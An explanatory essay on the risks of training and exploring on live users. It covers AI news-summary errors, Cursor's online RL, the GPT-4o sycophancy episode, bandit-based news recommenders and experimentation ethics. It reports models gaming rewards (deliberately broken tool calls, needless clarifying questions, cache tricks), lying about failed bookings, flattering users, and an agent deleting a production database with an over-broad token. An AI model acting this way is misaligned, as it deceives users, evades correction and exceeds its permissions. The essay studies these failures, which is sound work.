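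In November a journalist noticed that the feature had turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". In December it falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert appeared to come from the BBC's app. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that other false alerts with the BBC's logo said Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it was played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

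The BBC complained in December 2024. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, and then offered only an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. More errors followed, including an alert that attributed to the Washington Post the false news that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had lost his job (Pearl, 2026, *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*). Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025.

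Apple brought back notification summaries for news in a test version that July. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the red warning beside the setting: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." Pearl found the warning still there in August 2026.

Apple's model made the kind of mistake any summariser sometimes makes, and no report suggests that it was experimenting on its users. The case still shows the harm a bad draft can do outside the laboratory. In training, "Netanyahu arrested" would have received a low score, or at worst a high one by mistake, before the next update. On a lock screen, it gave people false news about a head of government under the name of a newspaper they trusted. Many people glance at an alert and never open the story, so they had nothing to check it against. The setting was also not quite low-stakes,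 because two months passed between the first reported error and the suspension, and a better model would not have corrected what people already believed.

Other errors are too slight for any single reader to catch. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* reports a test in which Apple's model summarised 900 ambiguous messages about people from different social groups. The model invented a connection in 15% of the summaries, and 72% of those connections followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of the size invented connections in 6%. Since the messages were deliberately ambiguous, the rate in ordinary use is presumably lower. But a rater who compares a handful of drafts at a time would be unlikely to notice such a pattern, and a reward model trained on that rater's choices would not learn to penalise it.

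### Errors in medical records

A bad summary would probably do the most harm in medicine. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared records of a senior physician's first ward round for patients with acute poisoning. Physicians wrote some of the records, and two models from late 2025 wrote the others. These records combine information about a patient and aren't strictly summaries, but they can go wrong in the same ways.

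| Mean errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models made clearly more errors than the physicians, and about four-fifths of the gap came from omissions. They invented facts, the error language models are notorious for, no more often than the physicians did. Omissions are harder than false statements for a doctor checking the drafts to catch, because finding them requires going back to the patient's notes, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

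It is less clear how much harm such errors do. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits by two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. It found both inventions and omissions, but rated the average error's potential for harm as low. A low average is weak reassurance, because a few errors could still be serious. Suppose that one error in 1,000 is serious and that a hospital produces 50 records a day. A serious error would then occur about every nine days at GPT-5.1's rate and about every two weeks at the physicians' rate. The physicians' rate is the fair comparison because, without the model, a tired doctor would write the records.

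The harm a summariser's mistake can do therefore depends on what the summary is for and whether anyone acts on it unchecked. During training, nobody uses the drafts to make decisions. A hospital's summariser can explore about as freely as one for Reddit posts, since a wrong dose in a practice draft reaches no patient, provided that the raters are treated decently and the practice records don't expose anyone's private details. But after release, the frozen model will keep producing whatever the reward model overrated in training, for every patient. Developers need to take care over what the reward penalises and who checks the finished drafts. If they keep training on the drafts that live users receive, some of the bad ones will reach people who rely on them.

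## Coding assistants and chatbots that learn from live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, continually trains its models on whether programmers keep or reject the code the models write. Customers may get several new versions of a model in a day. Most mistakes do little harm, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit and has lost only a few minutes. But the mistakes now affect people who are trying to get work done, instead of raters paid to read bad drafts.

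### Learning when to show nothing

Cursor's forerunner to this was Tab, an autocomplete model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

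0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's size.

As with the summarisers, training makes high-reward actions more probable. The calculation works only for actions that the current version chose, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect new data. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

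The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the gain came from leaving out unwanted ones. But like the greedy system in the two-action example, a model that withholds too many suggestions gets no evidence of its mistake unless it sometimes shows one that it predicts users will reject.

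### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage than an autocomplete model because it edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), published in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how they had extended live training to the agent. Each training cycle has five steps.

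1. Cursor serves the current version to users and collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from their sessions.
2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the tests show no significant deterioration, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

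The cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, the short cycle means nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Data from older versions would make training more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. Users' reactions are also a noisy signal, so each update needs a great many of them.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results.

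| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. The company did not publish the rates behind the percentages, so it is hard to tell how much the first two helped programmers.

### Why Cursor uses real people

Composer does most of its learning before customers use it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, each on its own virtual machine with controlled internet access. The model can damage a database there without anyone losing data.

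In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says that a model in simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which lets the training algorithm compare the attempts, while a live user's request gets only one. A failed attempt in simulation wastes some computing time, but a strange response gives a customer a bad experience. Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Live training can therefore only improve a model that is already good.

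Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing it. A virtual machine can run the same commands as a programmer's laptop, but a model that imitates the programmer introduces errors. Composer could learn to satisfy the imitation and still annoy real people. Cassano also reports that models can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in the simulated one to get a higher reward. Training on real sessions removes both the simulated user and the simulated environment.

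### What the loop taught by mistake

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which have to follow a set format. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call, which let the model avoid penalties by making invalid calls.

Suppose Composer succeeds at a hard task one time in five, earning 1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Broken calls were left out of the training data, so training never directly discouraged them, and they could become more likely as genuine attempts became less likely. Composer began to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The company does not explain how its engineers noticed the problem.

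The other fault was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. It did so because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This fault was harder to tell from good behaviour, since programmers do want a question when their request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive never shifted back towards editing, and without intervention the editing rate would have dropped steeply. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

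A fault like this can even improve the published measures. For example, if 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and users keep 95% of the easy edits and half of the hard ones, they keep 86 edits out of 100. If Composer instead answers half of the hard requests with a question, it makes only 90 edits, and users keep 81 of them. The share kept rises from 86% to 90%, although the code is no better and Composer has done less of the work. A company that tracked only this share would mistake the fault for an improvement, though nothing suggests that the fault explains the gain for Composer 1.5.

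### Can users catch a cheating model?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's screen and the reward calculation may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users with work to finish will object, and each attempt then "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

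This is partly right, because it is difficult to pass off a broken program as a success to somebody who needs to run it. But Cursor's examples are weak support. A reward drawn from real sessions taught the model to ask needless questions, and monitoring caught the problem.

Developers can sometimes catch cheating in a simulation without relying on users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how a later model, asked to rebuild a deleted feature, found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another task, the model decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both tricks with automated monitoring tools.

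Users can also report only the problems they notice in time. Composer usually receives their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole in code that the programmer was happy to keep may take months to show up. By then, the training algorithm will already have counted the edit as a success.

Jackson and colleagues say their argument holds only if the reward captures what users truly want. This is roughly achievable for code, which either does its job or doesn't. It is harder in conversation, because a person may like a reply that harms them.

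### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into this problem with ChatGPT. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24–25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

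OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It learned from live users more slowly than Cursor did, making five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

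OpenAI did not catch the model's flattery in its tests before release. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the automated and A/B test results.

By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. So the flattering version was in use for up to five days.

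OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even subtle updates. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces part of the company's first statement, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

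Users did eventually expose the flattery by complaining, which supports Cursor's position. But their ratings had helped cause it, and it had looked like an improvement in the A/B test.

### Training on approval

Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that this could get much worse. The researchers used small language models that already had safety training, chiefly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the assistant on the ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the assistant explored only through the ordinary randomness of its sampling.

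In one setting the assistant had to make bookings, such as flights, with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. Composer's faults were milder versions of the same behaviour, since it too learned to avoid attempts that would earn a bad rating. In other settings the assistant learned to agree with extreme political opinions, to leave out the dangers of something the user was considering, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

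The most worrying result came when the researchers had only 2% of users in the therapy-like setting reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Checking the average reply would probably not have revealed the problem.

The researchers' remedies only partly worked. When they mixed in ordinary safety-training data, the assistant did better on public safety tests but remained almost as harmful in the therapy-like setting, even when that data made up 75% of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

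Williams and colleagues built the users' weaknesses into the simulation, and they admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. Their experiments show what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users reward it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of the chatbot on a combination of this score and scores for helpfulness and safety, with a different weight on hearts in each version. They released all three to randomly chosen users, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

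| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models learned to say goodbye, sometimes at every turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores also fell. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. Per million replies, the most heavily trained version received about 280 more hearts and produced about 20,800 more replies containing "bye". The number of hearts kept rising, so user feedback did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by reading the replies.

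In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote whole messages for users to send to their partners, and some who sent them later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

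In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study is observational, and people who rate chats may not be typical. Some may want to be told what to do. Even so, the finding is direct evidence that a system trained on thumbs-up ratings would sometimes get a higher reward for the more harmful reply.

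Cursor's claim therefore holds best where users can check the result quickly and dislike being cheated. It fails where users can't see what went wrong, as in the booking task, and where they enjoy the harmful behavior. A developer who trains on users' approval needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on that approval.

### The same error for everyone

Over one weekend, the GPT-4o update changed the advice that ChatGPT gave its users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's first statement. A human adviser who flatters people can mislead only their own clients. Releasing a new version is a single decision, but its L, the loss from a bad outcome, is the sum of the losses to everyone who uses it.

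Rare faults matter because chatbots have so many users. Sharma and colleagues found severe risks in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and they cite a later figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each of those users had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 conversations went badly wrong, there would be 80,000 such conversations a week.

An A/B test can miss faults of this size even if the developer counts them. Suppose a new version raises the number of harmful replies from 100 per million to 120. In a test with a million replies from each version, chance alone would produce an increase that large about one time in eleven, so the developer could not be confident that the new version was worse. In a billion replies, it would give 20,000 more harmful ones than the old version.

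Cursor can replace a bad version within hours, which OpenAI could not do. But a five-hour release cycle gives experts little time to get to know each version, and experts were the ones who noticed that something was off about GPT-4o.

### When a mistake can delete a database

An agent that can run commands or make payments may cause harm before anyone has read its reply, whereas a user who gets bad advice can still decide whether to follow it.

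On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database records that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. The agent was running in Cursor but used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not Composer, so Cursor's live training did not cause the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion also erased the backups stored with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

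Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave full rights to the whole account, far more than the work required. The agent used it to send a deletion command straight to Railway's servers. Users who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a command sent this way took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

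A five-hour training cycle is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. The deletion would also barely affect the next update, because it is one event among billions of tokens of ordinary work. The model would have to delete many databases before the reward made it noticeably more careful. Protection has to come from outside the learning process, through access tokens with narrow permissions and deletions that users can undo. Railway's delay, for example, turns a potentially permanent loss into a temporary disruption.

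Later that year, an AI agent with access to a television show's production server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. This comes from an early report, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

An agent that is still learning from its users needs the same precautions when it spends money. It can reasonably book a hotel room with free cancellation, but it should not make a bank transfer unless a person has confirmed the amount and the recipient.

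## News recommenders: exploring in order to notice change

A news website chooses which story to put at the top of the page for each visitor. If it chooses badly, the visitor sees a dull headline and moves on, which is a smaller harm than a flattering chatbot or an error-prone coding agent can do. But a news recommender has more reason than either to keep exploring after release, because new stories arrive every hour and interest in old ones can jump or collapse within a day.

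Recommenders therefore explore on purpose. They show some visitors a story other than their best guess and record the probability of making that choice. Developers can use those records to estimate how a different policy would have performed without running it.

### Learning from recorded odds

Choosing a story for a reader is a contextual bandit problem, meaning a bandit problem in which the system has some information about each case before it chooses. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a service that Microsoft built for such problems. For every decision, the service logs the context x (such as the reader's age and location), the action a, the reward r (1 for a click, 0 for none) and the probability p with which it chose that action. From N such records, developers can estimate the average reward of any other policy π:

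ips(π) = (1/N) Σ 1[π(x) = a] × r / p.

The term 1[π(x) = a] is 1 if policy π would have shown that reader the same story and 0 if not, so only records where the choices match contribute to the estimate. Each click in those records counts 1/p times, to make up for similar readers who saw something else. Statisticians call p the propensity and the method inverse propensity scoring.

Suppose a site has one story about politics and one about sport. It shows each reader the politics story with probability 0.9 and the sport story with probability 0.1. After 1,000 readers, the log looks like this:

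| Readers | Story shown | p | Times shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | Politics | 0.9 | 450 | 27 |
| Under 30 | Sport | 0.1 | 50 | 8 |
| 30 and over | Politics | 0.9 | 450 | 54 |
| 30 and over | Sport | 0.1 | 50 | 2 |

The site received 91 clicks, a rate of 9.1%. We can use the same records to estimate the rate if the site showed sport to readers under 30 and politics to everyone else. The eight clicks on sport by younger readers count as 8/0.1 = 80, and the 54 clicks on politics by older readers count as 54/0.9 = 60. The estimate is therefore 140 clicks per 1,000 readers, or 14%, even though nobody has run this policy. Simply dividing the 62 clicks by the 500 readers who saw what the policy would have shown them gives 12.4%, which is too low because younger readers are half of the audience but only a tenth of those 500.

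The formula gives the right answer on average, but the estimate from a single log can be misleading. More than half of this estimate comes from eight people, and one more click among them would have raised it by a percentage point. The problem gets worse as p gets smaller. If the site had never shown younger readers the sport story, the log would contain no evidence about how they respond to it.

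Developers can reuse the same records to evaluate any number of policies, which is a great advantage over an A/B test. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies this way takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests. But the recorded probabilities have to be right. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes lock a story in place, and the log may then wrongly pair the editors' choice with the probability of the system's own choice. When the researchers simulated this error by overriding 10% of the actions in their training data, the performance they estimated in training differed by a factor of three from what they measured in testing.

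### Yahoo's front page

In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used records from the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page to test several ways of exploring. The panel featured one story from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. In May 2009, for a randomly selected share of visits, Yahoo picked the featured story at random. The researchers tuned their algorithms on 4.7 million of these visits from one day and compared them on about 36 million from the following week.

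Because every story in the pool had the same chance of being shown, the researchers could use a simpler method than weighting. They replayed the log one visit at a time. If the algorithm under test chose the story that the visitor had actually seen, they kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise they skipped it. With K stories in the pool, this keeps one visit in K on average, so a pool of 20 would leave about 1.8 million of the 36 million.

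Their own algorithm, LinUCB, adapts the upper confidence bound to each reader by using the reader's characteristics to estimate a story's click rate and that estimate's margin of error. One version learned about each story separately, and another also learned patterns shared by many stories.

The researchers imagined Yahoo letting the algorithm explore on a small share of visits and show the story that currently looked best on the rest. The table gives click rates relative to the rate from picking stories at random.

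| Algorithm | Main traffic | Exploring traffic | Main traffic, learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, same for all readers | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound, same for all readers | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| LinUCB, stories learned separately | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, with shared patterns | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

On the main traffic, LinUCB's best result was 12.5% above epsilon-greedy's. It also beat the score of 1.615 that Yahoo could have achieved by showing everybody the most popular story, chosen with hindsight. When only 1% of the data was available for learning, the version of LinUCB with shared patterns was 20% ahead of epsilon-greedy. These gains were measured by replaying old traffic, not in a live test.

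The middle column matters more for the readers the system experiments on. Readers in the exploring traffic clicked 17% less often than those in the main traffic under epsilon-greedy, but only 4% less often under LinUCB with shared patterns. Exploration worsens these readers' recommendations much less when the system chooses what to try by how uncertain it is about each option, instead of at random.

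### How quickly news goes stale

Li and colleagues proved that their replay is equivalent to a live run if visits are independent and conditions don't change. Conditions on a news site do change, and Agarwal and colleagues measured how fast.

The system ordered stories that MSN's editors had already selected. It used the epsilon-greedy rule with epsilon at 33%, so a third of its choices were random. It waited ten minutes for a click before learning from a decision. The wait was the same for every story, because otherwise clickbait, which people click quickly, would have gained a temporary advantage. MSN received a new version of the model every five minutes.

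In a two-week live test, readers clicked over 25% more often on one homepage panel than they did with the editors' ordering. On a second panel with ten times the traffic, the gain was 5.3%. The number of visits per reader and the average length of a visit stayed the same or improved, which suggests that the system had not simply learned to promote clickbait. When the researchers replayed a day of traffic, a new policy overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 decisions, which take about a minute at 1,000 requests a second.

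They then trained a policy on one day's data and froze it. The next day, it earned 73% of the clicks that a policy trained on that day's data would have earned. The day after that, it earned 46%.

### Changes that monitoring can miss

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind of distributional shift in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a news site might get more young readers at the weekend, with the same tastes as young readers on weekdays. The relation can also change, as when an earthquake makes the same readers want different stories.

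Through ordinary monitoring, a site can detect a change in its readers from its visitor records, even before anyone clicks, and a loss of interest in a story it is showing from a falling click rate. But a story the site never shows can become more appealing to readers without the site detecting it, like the untried action in the two-action example.

The 46% figure from MSN compares the old policy with a fresh one, and the researchers could make that comparison only because the site was still showing some stories at random. Without exploration, MSN's operators would have had only the old policy's click rate. If that rate fell, they couldn't have told whether the policy was stale or it was a slow news day. The rate wouldn't have fallen at all if better stories had appeared while the old ones kept their appeal.

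Even retraining every five minutes doesn't solve this problem if all the fresh data come from stories the policy already favours.

### Exploring too little now costs more later

How much can a system save by exploring less? Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a limit. Take a policy that makes T decisions, and let R₀ be its expected regret if nothing changes. Now suppose that an inferior action becomes the best one for a single stretch of time, which begins at a random moment, and let R₁ be the expected regret in that case. Then

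R₁ ≥ C × T / R₀,

where C depends on the sizes of the rewards and on how hard the change is to detect, but not on T. A policy that explores very little when nothing changes must therefore lose heavily when something does.

While nothing changes, every try of the inferior action adds to the regret, so a policy can have a low R₀ only if it makes few such tries. A few tries spread over many decisions leave long gaps between them. If the action improves during a gap, the policy gets no evidence of it and carries on as before, losing reward at every decision. With half as many tries, the gaps are twice as long. Bunching the tries together doesn't help, since it lengthens the gaps elsewhere.

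The inequality also means that R₀ × R₁ is at least C × T, so under any policy at least one of the two must be √(CT) or larger.

The standard upper-confidence-bound policy is far from this balance. With fixed rewards, its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions, T, which is the best possible rate. If rewards change, however, its regret can be of the order of T/log T. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, its regret would be about 14 without a change and up to about 72,000 with one, compared with about 1,000 in either case for a balanced policy.

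Garivier and Moulines also found a weakness in how the standard policy handles actions it does take. In a simulation of 10,000 decisions, two actions succeeded 50% and 30% of the time. A third succeeded 40% of the time, except between decisions 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. The standard policy found the improvement quickly, because it had tried the third action rarely and its margin for uncertainty was still wide. But after the action got worse again, the policy took a very long time to return to the first one, because it was still averaging in the earlier successes. After 2,000 decisions at 90%, it takes roughly 8,000 at 40% to bring the average down to 50%, and only 5,000 decisions remained.

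The remedy is to rely less on old results. The researchers analysed one version of the policy that gives recent results more weight and another that uses only results from a recent window. If the number of changes is known in advance, both can come within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. MSN similarly reset its learning rate every day to keep old data from slowing the model's response to new data.

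### Choosing the rate

A rough calculation shows how much to explore. Suppose that a system explores at rate ε, that it needs n tries of an alternative to notice a change, and that T decisions pass between changes. Every wrong choice costs the same, whether the system makes it to explore or because it hasn't yet noticed a change. Exploring then costs εT wrong choices. Collecting n tries takes n/ε decisions, and until then the system keeps choosing wrongly. The total is

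εT + n/ε.

This total is smallest when its two terms are equal, at ε = √(n/T), where it equals 2√(nT). For n = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the best rate is 1%.

| Exploration rate | Lost to exploring | Lost before noticing | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10.1% |

The two losses multiplied together equal nT whatever the rate, so cutting one by a factor of ten raises the other by the same factor. The bound of Garivier and Moulines has the same form. A system that never explores doesn't detect the change and could lose the full million.

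Even on a busy site, where a million decisions can pass in 17 minutes, exploring on 1% of them would probably be too little for MSN, because clicks are a noisy signal. Detecting a rise in a story's click rate from 4% to 5% takes about 3,000 tries, or 60,000 for 20 stories. The formula then gives a best exploration rate of about 24%, not far from the 33% that MSN used. At 24%, about half of all decisions would be wrong, but the harm is small because a wrong choice loses only one click per hundred readers.

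The best exploration rate is lower when a wrong exploratory choice does more harm than an ordinary wrong choice. If it does c times as much harm, the best rate is √(n/(cT)). With c at 10,000, the rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. Collecting 100 tries would then take all million decisions between changes, so the system would notice each change just as the next one arrived. Exploration would be nearly useless for noticing change, and operators would need another method, such as the monitoring of ordinary traffic that robotaxi fleets rely on.

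### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a current system that chooses among five push messages. It uses LinUCB but picks a message at random 10% of the time, so the recorded probability of sending any given message is never below 2%.

The developers used the random sends to compare different rewards on real data. The result a company wants often arrives too late to learn from, so the system has to learn from a quicker signal. In their case study, a check on logged data showed before launch that one candidate reward would have steered the system away from the company's main goal. OpenAI had no such warning about the thumbs-up ratings that helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users. However, the single deployment in the case study produced too little data to show that any candidate reward beat the existing policy.

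Delayed feedback also makes changes harder to notice. MSN could wait ten minutes for a click, but a podcast service may want to know whether a listener still follows a show two months later. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test of a podcast recommender that learned from listeners' early activity instead of waiting for the final result. The recommender apparently suggested more of the new shows that listeners stuck with, judging by 60 days of activity.

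Developers who keep no record of random choices have more trouble judging a new policy. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that looks for videos that follow logically from what a person has watched but that popularity alone would not bring up. Standard tests on past data would penalise this, because they reward a recommender for reproducing what people watched under the old one. The developers therefore relied on several weeks of live A/B tests on a platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%, with no significant increase in negative feedback.

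### Experiments on people who have not agreed to them

Few readers of a news site know that the top story may be an experiment. In 2014 many people were angry to learn that a Facebook study had altered the emotional content of the posts shown to more than half a million users. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes how Facebook randomly hid posts with negative words from one group and posts with positive words from another, and compared each with a control group. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern.

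Kramer, one of the researchers, defended the study in a post quoted in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). The team wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out, and was also concerned that gloomy posts might drive people away from Facebook.

The organisers of the *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* argue that tests meant only to improve a technical system are still experiments on people if they vary what people experience. They include algorithms that explore automatically, so their argument covers a news recommender even though it is not trying to learn about emotions. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, judge such algorithms by three principles: respect for users' autonomy, low risk, and a fair distribution of that risk.

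Fairness is the least obvious of the three. An algorithm like LinUCB explores most where it is least certain, often with readers who differ from the majority, so those readers get more than their share of poor recommendations. They may also gain the most, since without exploration the system would keep offering them what the majority likes. Bird and colleagues worry more about transport and healthcare, where large populations depend on the service and can't easily go elsewhere.

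The best-known reply to the objection is Meyer's (2015) *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*. Suppose an employer wants staff to save more for retirement and is considering a letter that tells them what their colleagues save. Nobody would object if the employer sent everyone the old letter, or sent everyone the new one on a hunch. Meyer argues that it should then be acceptable to send each letter to half the staff and find out which works. Companies already impose untested choices on people without consent, and by testing they can at least learn what those choices do.

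Ryan Calo objected that some companies experiment to extract more money from their customers. Meyer's argument does not cover such cases, because it applies only to low-risk tests in which the people exposed also stand to benefit and asking for consent would spoil the result. Meyer also favours advance review by people with less stake in the experiment, and telling the subjects afterwards. On those grounds, Meyer thought Facebook's researchers should have sought a review and informed the users.

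Researchers disagree about whether people dislike experiments as such. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn found in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worse of the two policies in it. They attributed earlier evidence of a stronger aversion to a statistical error. Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues ran five further studies for *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020) and found that people often object to an experiment even when they approve of both policies. If Heck and colleagues are right, a company can't assume that its users will accept an experiment just because each version is harmless.

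Random headlines meet Meyer's conditions quite well. Editors have approved every story in the pool, the worst outcome is a dull recommendation, and today's readers benefit from what the system learned yesterday. But a recommender makes thousands of choices a second, so reviewers can examine only the pool of options and the rules for exploring it, whereas they can examine an employer's single decision to test two letters. That is adequate for news stories, but much less so if an option could hurt somebody in a way the reviewers hadn't foreseen.

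A site could explore only on readers who volunteer. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, studied a related alternative at Twitter, in which researchers compare users who chose a setting with those who didn't. This was a poor substitute for a randomised experiment, because people who choose a setting differ from those who don't. Randomising among volunteers would avoid part of this problem, but the site would still learn mostly about the kind of reader who volunteers.

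Openness would be easier to achieve. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* describes research in which nearly 40% of users valued transparency above everything else about a platform's experiments, including their purpose and effects. In Meyer's example, telling staff about the two letters in advance would change how they behaved. A news site doesn't have that reason for secrecy, because it can announce that it picks some stories at random without saying which ones, and readers will still click on whatever interests them.

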